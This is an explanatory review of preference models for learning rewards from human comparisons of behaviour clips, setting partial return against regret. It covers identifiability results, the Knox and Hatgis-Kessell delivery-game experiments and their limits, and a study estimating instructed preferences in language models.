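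Knox and colleagues also simulated gambles on small grids, with 3,000 comparisons per grid. Regret led to near-optimal policies every time. When the gamble paid either 100 or −1,000 points, partial return did so on all ten grids if the answers were noisy, but on none if they were perfect. When the gamble paid 1,000 or −50, partial return failed on all ten grids whether or not the answers were noisy.

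Perfect answers can also fail to reveal the best behavior when every move has a predictable result. Suppose a van can reach its destination by one rough road, which loses 10 points, or by two ordinary roads taken one after the other. If each ordinary road loses 4 points, the longer route loses 8 and is better. If each loses 6, the longer route loses 12 and the rough road is better. Viewers who compare single moves will prefer an ordinary road to the rough one in both cases, so their answers don't show which route is better. Clips of two moves would reveal the better route here, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar task for any fixed clip length.

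### Constants and discount factors

Noise can't solve the earlier problem with the van, where adding a constant to every reward fits the answers equally well but can make the van drive back and forth forever. If both clips have $n$ steps, adding $c$ to every reward raises both scores by $nc$, so the difference between the scores and the predicted error rate stay the same. The constant is harmless if all episodes from a given state have the same length, because it raises every possible return equally. It matters in tasks where the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts, which includes most tasks with a goal.

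The learner can detect the constant if the episode ends partway through some clips. Suppose the van reaches the goal in one move and then stands still in one clip, and makes two ordinary moves in another. If each move scores −1, the clips total −1 and −2, and 73% of viewers should prefer the early arrival. If each move scores 1, the totals are 1 and 2, and only 27% should. Knox and colleagues use such clips and set the reward to zero after an episode ends.

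Knox and colleagues call this remedy imperfect because viewers may not assign zero value to the time after the end. For example, a van that finishes early might be free to make another delivery. Other researchers have normalized the learned rewards or made all episodes the same length. These methods also involve choosing a constant, and Knox and colleagues complain that the papers don't discuss the assumptions about people's goals behind that choice. Regret avoids the problem because any constant that changes which actions are optimal also changes the regret of some clips.

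Partial return also fails if clips contain only one step and the learner doesn't know the discount factor. Suppose that one action earns 1 point immediately and another leads to 2 points one step later. The delayed reward is worth 1.8 points with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes it the better choice, but only 0.8 points with a discount factor of 0.4. Discounting begins with the second step of a clip, so viewers who judge single steps by their rewards give the same answers in both cases. Regret depends on the discount factor even for single steps, because it includes the value of what comes later.

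### When ambiguity is harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes to a reward function leave different kinds of data unchanged. It treats the remaining ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. The table shows the paper's results for viewers who judge by partial return, with a known discount factor and, for noisy answers, a known temperature.

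| What viewers compare | What their answers leave open | Do the answers determine the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with logistic noise | Rewards of steps that can't happen | Yes |
| Complete episodes, with logistic noise | Potential shaping, and rewards of steps the agent can't reach | Yes |
| Clips of any length, without noise | The scale of the rewards and sometimes their relative sizes | Not always |
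| Gambles between complete episodes, without noise | Scale, potential shaping, and rewards of steps the agent can't reach | Yes |

The first row is consistent with Knox and colleagues' finding that an added constant doesn't affect comparisons, because Skalse and colleagues let viewers compare clips of unequal length, including one in which nothing happens. If 73% of viewers prefer a certain step to nothing, that step must have a reward of 1. Pairs of equal length don't provide this reference point.

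The last row shows how to avoid the problem with the gamble. An experimenter can ask people whether they would rather have the safe payment or an equal chance of winning 11 points or losing 10, instead of showing them a win or a loss. If people answer this question perfectly, their choice reveals which action is better.

*Potential shaping* means giving each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adding the change in that number to the reward of every step. Leaving out discounting, the new reward is

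$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state after the step. Over a complete trip, the added terms cancel except for the first and last. In the van example, let $\Phi$ be the state value, so that cell 3 has −3 and the goal has 0. Every trip from cell 3 to the goal then gains exactly 3 points, whatever the route. Comparisons of such trips can't reveal the change, but the change also makes no difference to which route is best.

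With this choice of $\Phi$, a move from cell 3 toward the goal has a reward of −1 − 2 + 3 = 0, and a move away has a reward of −1 − 4 + 3 = −2. These are the optimal advantages, so potential shaping has turned the reward that people add up into the quantity that the regret model uses.

Ambiguity about the reward function can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learner's data depend only on action values, a reward function can fit the data perfectly and still imply any average reward at all for actions whose effects later change. Regret depends only on action values, so the result also applies to comparisons based on regret.

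For example, in the gamble, a prize of 11 with a loss of 10 has the same average as a prize of 1 with a loss of 0, so both produce exactly the same regret-based answers. If the chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%, the first version is worth −1.6 points on average and the second is worth 0.4. A learner that has seen only regret-based answers can't determine whether to keep gambling. Noisy answers based on partial return would, in principle, reveal the size of each prize and loss.

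Under the regret model, comparisons identify the best policy in the setting where people gave their answers, with only weak assumptions about their mistakes. Under the partial return model, they can reveal more about the rewards, but only if the noise has exactly the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues likewise say that their own results rely "very heavily" on the structure of the noise and on unlimited data.

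### Why a good fit can't identify the model

All these results take the preference model as given. A learner that has only people's answers must also work out whether people add up rewards or judge decisions, and the flexibility of the reward function makes this harder.

In 2023, Knox and colleagues wrote partial return and regret as one formula, in which a clip's score is the sum of a number $g$ for each step. This number is the reward if people judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage if they judge by regret. A learner that assumes partial return and can assign any reward to any step can therefore reproduce regret-based answers exactly by treating the optimal advantage as the reward.

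The same trick works for other models in a fixed environment without discounting:

| How people actually judge | "Reward" that makes partial return give the same answers |
|---|---|
| Regret | $A^*(s,a)$ |
| Change in expected return | $r(s,a,s') + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$ |
| Bootstrapped return, if both clips start in the same state | $r(s,a,s') + V(s') - V(s)$ |

In the last two rows, the state values in the middle of a clip cancel, as they do in the formula for regret. Bootstrapped return needs the extra condition because it doesn't subtract the value of the starting state.

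Partial return is a special case of bootstrapped return because, as Marklund and Van Roy noted, people who add up rewards act as if every state had a value of zero. In a single environment, then, bootstrapped return can reproduce anything that partial return can, and partial return with unrestricted rewards can reproduce anything that regret can.

A good fit alone isn't evidence for regret over partial return with a free-form reward, because the partial return model is more flexible and fits the training answers at least as well, however people judge. If people judge by regret and data are scarce, the regret model may predict new answers better, since it allows fewer possibilities. This advantage disappears as the data grow, and it depends on how researchers train the flexible model.

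Comparisons alone can still be evidence against the regret model. In every state, at least one action has an optimal advantage of zero, so the best single move from cell 1 must tie with the best single move from cell 3, whatever the person wants. If viewers consistently prefer clips that start in cell 1, whichever moves the vans make, regret can't explain their answers under any reward function. Partial return can, by giving higher rewards to moves from cell 1. Such a failure would be informative, but its absence would be little evidence for regret over free-form partial return.

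Restricting the reward function can also separate the models. Suppose the reward can depend only on which cell the van enters. Entering cell 2 from cell 3 has an advantage of 0, while entering it from cell 1 has an advantage of −2, so a single reward for cell 2 can't match both. But a restriction like this is an assumption about what people care about, so it is useful only when researchers have other reasons to believe it.

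### Goals and irrationality

The van is a mild case of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified in splitting behavior into a reward function and a planner. One explanation of people's answers is that every move loses 1 point and people judge decisions. Another is that moves toward the goal score 0, moves away lose 2 points, and people add up the points they see. Both explanations predict the same answer for every pair of clips on that map.

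Both of these explanations are plausible, unlike the absurd ones that Armstrong and Mindermann warned about. Both would remain even if we ruled out explanations in which people care about nothing or always choose the opposite of what they want.

Simplicity doesn't clearly favor either explanation, because both must include information about the route to the goal. If the viewer judges by regret, the reward function can be a simple penalty of 1 point per move, but the viewer has to know the value of every cell. Adding up rewards is a simpler way to judge, but it requires a reward function with the route already built in.

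*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two ways researchers have tried to improve behavioral models. Some build in findings from psychology, such as people's tendency to avoid risk. Others try to learn the model from data. One group split the task into two steps, learning how people behave and then what they want, and reported significant practical difficulties. Both approaches need information beyond a single set of choices.

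### Experiments that separate the models

The most direct solution is to teach participants a reward function. If they know that every move loses 1 point, and they want what they have been taught to want, a researcher can no longer explain their answers by assigning 0 points to moves toward the goal. The test is only as good as the teaching, because a participant who enjoys watching the van go in a particular direction still has a private reward.

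When viewers have been taught the reward, researchers can choose the start and end states of clips to measure which parts of the score people use. The pairs below come from the earlier van examples, and the percentages are the predicted shares of viewers who choose the first clip. The bootstrapped return column assumes that viewers estimate future rewards correctly.

| First clip and second clip | Starts | Ends | Partial return | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
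|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 straight to the goal; cell 3 to 4, then back to the goal | Same | Same | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Cell 3 to 2 to 1; cell 3 to 4 to 5 | Same | Different | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Cell 1 straight to the goal; cell 3 straight to the goal | Different | Same | 88% | 88% | 50% |

Pairs with the same start and end can't distinguish between these models, but they help measure how noisy people's answers are. Pairs with different ends show whether people consider what comes next, and pairs with different starts show whether they adjust for a good or bad starting position.

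Knox and colleagues designed their human experiment along these lines. They listed every three-step segment on their map, formed nearly 30 million pairs, and sorted the pairs by differences in partial return and state value and by whether the two segments' starts and ends matched. They deliberately included many pairs that are ranked differently by partial return and regret.

They also fitted a model that contains both scores as special cases. Without chance, its score is

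$$f(\sigma) = w_1 V^*(s_{\text{start}}) + w_2 \sum_t r_t + w_3 V^*(s_{\text{end}})$$

Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to weights of −1, 1 and 1. Bootstrapped return with correct estimates corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 1. People don't have to match any of these exactly. Someone might give the starting position half the weight it has under regret, and a study that only tested which of two models fits better wouldn't detect this.

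When no reward has been taught, a second environment can provide some of the same evidence. Suppose the row of cells ends at cell 5, and a new road connects cell 5 directly to the goal. Viewers compare a move from cell 4 to cell 5 with a move from cell 4 to cell 3. On the old map, the regret model predicts that 88% will prefer the move to cell 3. On the new map, it predicts that 88% will prefer the move to cell 5, which leaves the van one move from the goal. A learner that treated the old advantages as fixed rewards would still predict 88% for cell 3.

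This test works because changing the roads changes the best way to get what people want, but should not change what they want. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest using several environments to reduce ambiguity about rewards. Viewers have to know about the new road. Otherwise, their answers will stay the same, and they will look like people who add up fixed rewards. The learner must also use one reward function for both maps. A large neural network that receives the map as an input could learn a different "reward" for each map and reproduce the regret model's answers again.

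A changed map doesn't show whether people judge decisions or prospects, because the new road affects both. To separate the two, experimenters could show participants the same clips of the gamble, with the prize at 11 points, but tell them different odds. If the chance of winning is 50%, the regret model predicts that 62% will prefer the losing gamble to the safe action. If the chance is 40%, gambling is a mistake, and the prediction falls to 17%. Partial return and change in expected return predict almost no votes for the losing gamble in either case. Because the clips stay the same while the odds change, a fixed reward function also can't reproduce the regret model's predictions.

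Repeated answers to the same pair help separate the score from the choice rule. A single vote is little evidence of whether people choose a clip 60% or 95% of the time. If many people see the same pair, researchers can estimate the share directly, and if each person answers more than once, they can tell whether individuals are unsure or the group is split. Very easy pairs help distinguish a higher temperature from random answers. If 71% choose the better clip when the scores differ by 1 point, the temperature could be about 1.1, or it could be 1 with a tenth of the answers given at random. When the scores differ by 8 points, the first explanation predicts that over 99% will choose the better clip, and the second predicts 95%.

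### Checking whether an experiment can find the right model

Before collecting answers, researchers can test their design with *model recovery*. They use one of the rival models to simulate answers for the pairs of clips they plan to show, then fit all the models to those answers and record which fits best. Repeating this many times with each model as the source shows how often the best-fitting model is the one that produced the answers. If it often isn't, then fitting real data best is only weak evidence for a model.

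Suppose that ten people compare the van's trip from cell 3 to cell 1 with its trip from cell 3 to cell 5, and that the reward is known. Partial return predicts a 50% chance of each answer, and regret predicts a 98% chance of choosing the trip to cell 1. The regret model fits better if at least nine people choose that trip.

| Simulated answers come from | Partial return fits better | Regret fits better |
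|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 99% | 1% |
| Regret | 1% | 99% |
| Regret, with 10% of answers at random | 14% | 86% |

Ten answers are enough to pick the right model in the first two rows. In the third, simulated people judge by regret but sometimes answer at random. The analysis doesn't allow for random answers, and it picks the wrong model about one time in seven. Simulations should therefore include plausible mistakes as well as each model in its pure form.

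Knox and colleagues ran a related test on 100 simulated maps. They generated answers with either partial return or regret, then learned rewards from them with the same model or the other one. For each set of answers, learning with the matching model led to the best policies. When the models didn't match, learning with partial return from regret-based answers worked better than learning with regret from answers based on partial return. But they scored the learned policies rather than how well each model fitted the answers, so the test doesn't show how often a comparison of fits would identify the right model.

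### Language models with instructed preferences

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to estimate preferences and decision errors at the same time. They told three language models how much weight to give to their own payoff, another player's payoff, inequality between the two, and the environment. This produced 23 profiles with numerical targets that the researchers could compare with their estimates.

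The language models played three games about shared resources with a scripted partner whose strategy they knew. A player who contributes little might not care about the partner, or might fail to think ahead. The researchers therefore estimated the four preferences together with five features of decision-making: how closely choices follow the estimated values, how much future outcomes count, how often the player looks only one round ahead, how strongly the player tends to repeat the last action, and how often the player chooses at random. They forced the main preference weights to add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would have the same effect as choices that follow the values more closely. They also repeated 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times, which helped them measure how consistent the choices were.

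The estimates correlated fairly well with the preferences the models were instructed to have. Correlations between targets and estimates ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 in the games, and were 0.83 in a separate set of one-off choices. Extreme preferences were the easiest to recover. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about reducing inequality (a target of 1), the average estimate in the games was 0.98.

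Moderate preferences were harder to tell apart. Target weights on payoffs of one-third and one-half produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. The correlation can still be high because the extreme profiles account for much of the variation. The results also depended on the game. Models told to care only about the environment had an average estimated weight on it of 0.99 in one game but 0.42 in another.

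A gap between target and estimate could arise because the method estimated the preference wrongly or because the language model didn't follow its instructions. To test this, the researchers fixed the preferences at their targets and estimated only the decision errors. This version predicted new choices less well than the one that estimated both preferences and errors, which suggests that at least some of the gaps reflect how the language models behaved. Parameters estimated in one game usually predicted choices in the others at least as accurately as assuming that the language model would follow its instructions perfectly.

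Better predictions don't prove that the method correctly separated preferences from errors in behavior, and Abels and colleagues say that estimating the two jointly doesn't guarantee a unique division. They compare the method's results with instructions rather than with independently verified preferences. Simulated players with preferences and errors set by the researchers would provide a stricter check, because any gap between the set values and the estimates would have to come from the method.

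## Experiments in which people are taught the reward

In 2022, Knox and colleagues taught people the payoffs of a driving game and then had them compare clips from the game. Their experiment is the main evidence that regret describes people's comparisons better than partial return does.

### The delivery game

Participants watched a delivery van on a map of 10 by 10 cells. The van moves one cell at a time in any of four directions, and each move has a payoff in dollars:

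| Event | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination, which ends the episode | +50 |
| Hitting a sheep, which ends the episode | −50 |
| Moving onto ordinary road | −1 |
| Moving onto brick | −2 |
| Coin in the cell | 1 more |
| Roadblock in the cell | 1 less |

Coins never disappear, but on ordinary road a coin only covers the cost of the move. If a move would take the van into a house or off the edge of the map, the van stays where it is, but the move still costs gas. The most profitable plan from every cell is to reach the destination.

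Clips for which the models predict different preferences are easy to construct. Suppose the van is several cells from the destination, on ordinary road, with a coin in the cell behind it. In clip A, it backs onto the coin, returns, and backs onto the coin again, losing $1 in total. In clip B, it drives three cells toward the destination and loses $3. Partial return favors A by $2. Regret favors B by $2, because B wastes nothing, while A spends $1 and leaves the van one cell farther from the destination.

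Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them $5 each. They told participants that the goal was to get the best financial outcome for the van, and never used the words "reward" or "return" in the instructions. Between instructions, participants drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules. They then played two rounds on the real map. Finally, they compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. For each pair, they could choose the left clip, the right clip, "same" or "can't tell." The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

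The researchers also discarded 93 of the 143 participants. Of these, 58 scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules, and the other 35 had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs. The data are public in the Texas Data Repository.

### Why there were two rounds of data collection

For the first round, Knox and colleagues sorted pairs by their differences in partial return and state value, as described in the previous section. At each chosen combination of the two differences, they sampled up to 20 pairs from each of four groups. The groups differed in whether both clips or neither ended the episode, and in whether the two clips had matching starts.

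These pairs worked well for regret but very badly for partial return. On a scale where 0 is the performance of a van that moves at random and 1 is the best possible, the policy learned with regret scored 0.999 and the policy learned with partial return scored −12.7. The low score came from the added constant discussed in the previous section, which the learner couldn't detect because both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the episode ended.

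In an undergraduate thesis about the project, *A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions*, Hatgis-Kessell explains that the team collected a second round of answers to help the partial return model. Some of the new pairs matched a clip that ended the episode with one that didn't. Others matched a clip with a copy that started one or two moves later, so the van in the copy arrived sooner and then stood still. When the researchers removed only this second kind of pair, the partial return policy's score fell back to −12.7.

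The first round supplied 1,437 of the 1,812 answers, which leaves 375 for the second, although the paper reports 311. The main tests used the combined data, so the partial return model benefited from help that a designer who simply trusted it might not have thought to provide.

### How well the models predicted people's answers

The simplest test held the difference in partial return constant. Knox and colleagues analyzed one set of pairs in which one clip earned exactly $1 less than the other, and another set in which it earned $2 less. If people add up rewards, nothing else about the clips should affect their answers within each set. But the more a clip's state value had improved relative to the other's, the more often people chose it. The rank correlations were at least 0.3, with p-values below 0.0001. This is strong evidence against pure partial return because it doesn't depend on the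 logistic curve or on any assumed temperature.

The second test measured how well each model predicted held-out answers. The researchers fitted a single scale for the dollar amounts to nine-tenths of the data, computed the cross-entropy loss on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every answer had been used as test data. The last column of the table converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the answers people chose.

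| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted combination | 0.548 | 58% |

The last model, from the previous section, gives separate weights to the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the end state. The fitted weights were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32, respectively. People therefore gave the value of a clip's end state nearly the same weight as the money earned in the clip, but they adjusted for the value of its starting state only about half as much as regret requires.

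To illustrate half an adjustment, suppose one van drives straight to the destination from the next cell and earns $50, while another drives straight there from three cells away and earns $48. Regret predicts an even split because both vans drove perfectly. With the fitted weights, 58% of viewers should choose the first van, compared with 66% if viewers ignored the starting position completely.

This places the participants roughly midway between regret and bootstrapped return with correct estimates, the latter of which gives the starting position no weight. Alternatively, half the participants may have adjusted fully and the other half not at all. Knox and colleagues don't report the prediction loss of a model that ignores the starting position, so it is unclear whether regret would have had a lower loss.

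They also tried adding a constant chance of a random answer to each model, as Christiano and colleagues had done. To their surprise, this didn't improve any of the losses, possibly because they had already excluded the least attentive participants.

### What a gap of 0.05 is worth

The losses of regret and partial return differ by only 0.047 per answer, but this adds up to about 85 over 1,812 answers. Because the loss is a logarithm, regret gave the whole set of answers a probability about $e^{85}$, or $10^{37}$, times as high as partial return did.

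That figure greatly exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the answers as 1,812 independent observations when each person supplied about 36 of them. Someone who settles on a rule such as "pick the van that ends up closer to the destination" will keep applying it, so their later answers add little information. If answers from the same person had a correlation of just 0.1, the dataset would be equivalent to about 400 independent answers, according to the usual formula for clustered surveys.

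The total can also hide differences between people. An advantage of 85 could arise if the data from all 50 people moderately favored regret, or if the data from 25 people each favored regret by 5 and the data from the other 25 each favored partial return by 1.6. The first case would support one model for everyone, while the second would mean that half the participants added up rewards.

A better analysis would compute the gap separately for each person, or predict the answers of people whose data were not used in the fit. The researchers deleted the workers' IDs for privacy, so outsiders can do either only if the public files label participants in some other way.

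The gap is also larger than it would be for randomly chosen clips, because the models disagree on many of the pairs. The second round may also have made prediction harder for partial return, even though it helped with learning. Suppose that one clip ends with the van reaching the destination, for a total of $48, and another ends one cell short of it, for a total of −$3. If the model's scale is set so that 58% of people choose the better clip when the difference is $1, partial return predicts that practically everyone will choose the clip in which the van arrives. If a few people choose the other clip, fitting their choices requires a smaller scale, and the model then predicts nearly even splits when clips differ by only $1 or $2. This is a failure of the model if people don't treat the $51 difference as decisive. Reporting separate losses for the two rounds would show how much of the gap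 comes from such pairs.

### Policies learned from the answers

Knox and colleagues then hid the payoffs and tried to recover them from the answers. They gave the learning algorithm the map and the kinds of event that could affect the payoff, so it had to estimate only six numbers. The researchers split the answers at random into training sets of equal size, learned a reward function from each set, and computed the best policy for it. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on the scale from random to perfect.

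With sets of about 18 to 91 answers, regret produced near-optimal policies more often than partial return did. The difference in performance was statistically significant for sets of 36 and 91 answers, but not for sets of 18 (p = 0.076). With 181 or more answers, both models always produced near-optimal policies. Regret still usually scored slightly higher, but the difference would hardly matter to the van's users. In practice, regret's advantage in this game was therefore that it needed fewer answers, provided the partial return model had the second-round pairs.

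The advantage was less clear on new maps. The researchers tested the reward functions learned from people's answers on 100 other maps with the same payoffs. For two of the seven training set sizes, partial return failed to reach near-optimal performance about twice as often as regret. For four sizes the models did about equally well, and none of the differences in average performance was significant.

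Better prediction also didn't guarantee better policies. The weighted combination had the lowest prediction loss of any model, but the regret model produced good policies at least as often at every training set size.

### Simulated answers on 100 maps

Knox and colleagues' tests on 100 simulated maps, described in the previous section, used no human data. The table shows the number of maps on which each model reached near-optimal performance when it learned from answers it had generated about random three-move clips.

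| Number of comparisons | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 51 |
| 10 | 52 | 66 |
| 30 | 73 | 83 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 |
| 300 | 86 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 95 |
| 3,000 | 91 | 96 |

Regret did better at every dataset size, with or without noise in the answers, although the difference wasn't significant with only three comparisons. A designer who could choose how people answer would therefore prefer them to judge by regret, at least for clips this short. In another test, on 30 maps with noise-free answers, partial return improved greatly as the clips got longer and roughly matched regret at 20 moves. Longer clips probably help because they include more of a decision's consequences. These results concern how informative the answers are, so they aren't evidence of which model people follow.

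### How far the human result reaches

Because a given move in a given state of the delivery game always has the same outcome, the data can't show whether participants were responding to good decisions or to good prospects. They show only that something beyond the rewards in the clip affected people's answers, and that the values of the clip's first and last states account for much of this effect.

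Participants had also only just learned the reward. They earned $5 whatever they chose, so they may not have cared about the van's profits. Someone watching a household robot has no list of payoffs and may work out what they want while watching. The game showed the destination and taught people to think about the final outcome, which should make it easier to consider what happens after a clip than it would be with an unfamiliar robot.

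Another concern is that the study excluded people because of the answers it was meant to explain. Of the 85 people who had passed the quiz, 35 were removed for preferring to hit a sheep. Removing them probably favors neither model directly, since both count a collision as a disaster. The quiz may have favored people who look ahead. Two of its seven questions asked whether driving into a roadblock or onto brick is ever a good choice, and the correct answer was yes, because a small loss now can avoid a longer detour. A person could miss both questions and still pass, so any such selection was mild.

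The training may have influenced people more strongly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the first experiment in their later paper taught people the game with the same procedure as the 2022 study. In that experiment, the practice screens displayed regret under the name "opportunity cost," which the researchers explained as the least money lost by taking this route instead of the best one. Participants then answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", which arguably prompts them to judge decisions. If the 2022 participants saw the same screens, they had practiced with the regret model's score before making any comparisons.

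That experiment's control group is probably the 2022 group under a different name, so it doesn't count as a replication. Like the 2022 group, it had two rounds, with 42 people in one and 8 in the other, and its second round supplied 375 answers.

Three other control groups in the same paper are more useful. During practice, they saw only the van's "score so far," which is partial return. The main question was neutral: "Which path do you prefer?" One group made its comparisons in a new game about a spaceship, with different payoffs. The table shows how many answers each model predicted correctly when its prediction was always the clip with the better score.

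| Control group | People | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery game, first group | 10 | 54% | 69% |
| Delivery game, second group | 9 | 55% | 70% |
| Spaceship game | 10 | 60% | 73% |

Regret did better by 13 to 15 percentage points each time, even though the practice screens had drawn attention to partial return. The "opportunity cost" display alone therefore probably does not explain the 2022 result. But the groups are very small, and the researchers again excluded many people, including 11 of the 20 in the second group. Both clips in a pair always started in the same cell, so the data can't be used to tell whether people adjust for the starting position. The data also come from the same laboratory as the original study.

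Even the best model in the 2022 study was only modestly better than guessing. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable. All of these models have a loss of at least 0.69 on an answer of "same", and if people are split 80 to 20 on a pair, no model can have an average loss below 0.50 on it. But the weighted combination's lower loss shows that regret left some predictable behavior unexplained. Researchers would need many answers to each pair to find out how much more there is to explain, and most pairs in this dataset had only one or two (1,812 answers over 1,245 pairs).

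### Other datasets of human comparisons

Robotics researchers have collected many more comparisons than this, but these are of little use for testing the models if nobody knows what the labelers wanted. Researchers can't assume that labelers wanted what a benchmark's built-in reward measures, because they may want something else, as Kim and colleagues' labelers did when they marked down a robot for flipping over.

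Recent data from real robots have the same limitation. Claru's *fold_pants_preferences*, an entry in a data company's catalogue, describes 4,390 human preference labels for 536 recordings of a robot arm folding pants. Its *plate_toast_preferences* entry describes 2,671 labels for 271 recordings of an arm putting toast on a plate, with judgments on 43 qualities. Neither entry mentions teaching the labelers a reward. The pants data include "reward labels," but numbers added to a recording afterwards don't show what the labelers were trying to achieve when they compared the recordings.

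| Comparisons | Is the labelers' reward known? | Can they separate the models? |
|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues, delivery game | Yes, taught in dollars | Partial return from regret, but not regret from change in expected return |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the three small control groups | Yes, taught | Partial return from regret, but not regret from bootstrapped return with correct estimates |
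| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots and Atari games | No, though the games have scores | Not without assuming what labelers wanted, and the instructions told them to ignore the future |
| Kim and colleagues, mazes, walking robots and robot arms | No, though the benchmarks have rewards | Not without assuming what labelers wanted |
| Claru, folding pants | No taught reward mentioned | Not on their own |
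| Claru, toast on a plate | No taught reward mentioned | Not on their own |

Researchers could make such data more informative without teaching labelers a full set of payoffs. For instance, they could tell labelers that only the time until the pants are folded matters, then show clips that stop at different stages of the job. Each second would carry the same penalty, so partial return would predict an even split between any two unfinished clips of equal length, while the models that count future rewards would predict that labelers prefer the clip with more progress. Researchers could keep the same recordings and change only the instructions and where the clips begin and end.

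## Whether wording and training change which model fits

New instructions that tell people what matters in a task may also change how they compare clips. The same person may add up rewards when asked which van made more money, but judge the decisions when asked which van drove better. If so, no single preference model is right, because the model that fits depends on how researchers word the question.

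In five experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow whichever model a learning algorithm assumes, without changing what people want. They argue that this would be useful even if researchers knew exactly how people form preferences, because a different model might be easier to compute with or need fewer answers.

In each experiment, the researchers taught people the payoffs of a grid game and randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of two groups that they tried to steer toward a target model. They used cross-entropy loss to check whether the target model predicted the steered group's answers better than the control group's. They also computed accuracy, the share of answers a model gets right if it always predicts the clip with the better score.

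| What the researchers changed | Target model | People (steered / control) | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, steered | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | p < 0.01 |
| Score shown on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | p < 0.01 |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | p < 0.01 |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | p < 0.01 |
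| Training in a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% (probably a misprint) | p < 0.01 |
| Training in a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Not significant |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | p < 0.05 |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | p = 0.69 |
| Question only, with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | p = 0.88 |
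| Question only, with random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | p = 0.41 |

### Showing the score on screen

In the first experiment, one group saw how much money each van made during the clip. Another group saw the most money each van could have made from its starting position, the most it could make given its moves so far, and the difference between the two, called regret. The control group saw only the clips. Everyone answered "Which shows better behavior?", and the researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers.

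People used them anyway. Each model's accuracy rose from about half to three-quarters. When the learner assumed the matching model, these people's answers also led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's did at almost every training set size.

But the groups didn't compare the same clips. A second round of data collection, with 25, 22 and 8 people, used pairs in which one van finishes early. These pairs made up 46% of the partial return group's data and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's. If they were easier to predict, the steered groups had an advantage, but it can't explain the whole effect. Even if the target model had predicted every second-round answer correctly, the different mix of pairs would have raised accuracy to only about 65% for partial return and 67% for regret.

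Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this experiment as a proof of concept, because a designer who could display these numbers would already know the reward function and wouldn't need to learn it.

### Training people to compute a score

In the second experiment, the researchers removed the numbers from the screen during the comparisons and taught people to calculate them. Ten people learned to calculate the "score so far," which is partial return. They calculated it for three clips, learned that the better path is always the one with the higher score, and practiced on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback. They were also told not to base their choice on what the van might earn later. Another ten people had similar training with the "biggest possible final score," which is the score so far plus the most the van can still earn. All three groups then compared the same 500 pairs, 50 per person.

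Both trained groups moved toward their target models, but the groups also answered different questions. The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group "which path has the highest score so far?", and the regret group "which path has the highest biggest possible final score". The trained groups had to calculate a score, so the experiment shows that people can learn to compute either score, but not that training changes what they prefer.

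The "biggest possible final score" also measures prospects rather than decisions. It is the bootstrapped return with correct estimates, and it ranks clips in the same order as regret only because both clips in a pair started in the same cell and the game involved no chance. Successfully teaching people to use it is therefore not evidence that they can learn to judge decisions separately from prospects.

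The significance tests treat the answers as independent, even though each group had only ten people. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, as in the previous section's example, 500 answers would count as about 85 independent ones. The 22-point rise in accuracy for partial return would still be clear, but the 7-point rise for regret would not.

Answers that agreed more closely with the assumed model also didn't always lead to better policies. When the learner assumed partial return, it did poorly with answers from people trained to use partial return. The researchers attribute this to the added constant, which such answers don't determine. Performance improved when they added 50 computer-labeled pairs in which one van reaches the destination early, so the undetermined constant was probably at least part of the problem.

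After the comparisons, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 among people taught partial return and 6.3 among those taught regret. People trained to add up rewards could do it, but many didn't think it was the right way to compare the clips.

### Training in one game and testing in another

A designer who doesn't know the reward function for a real task could still train people in a game with known payoffs and hope that the habit carries over. In the third experiment, people had the same training with the delivery van, then learned the rules of the spaceship game and made their comparisons there. They lost 5 points for an ordinary move and 15 for a move through an asteroid field, whereas moves in the delivery game cost $1 on road and $2 on brick.

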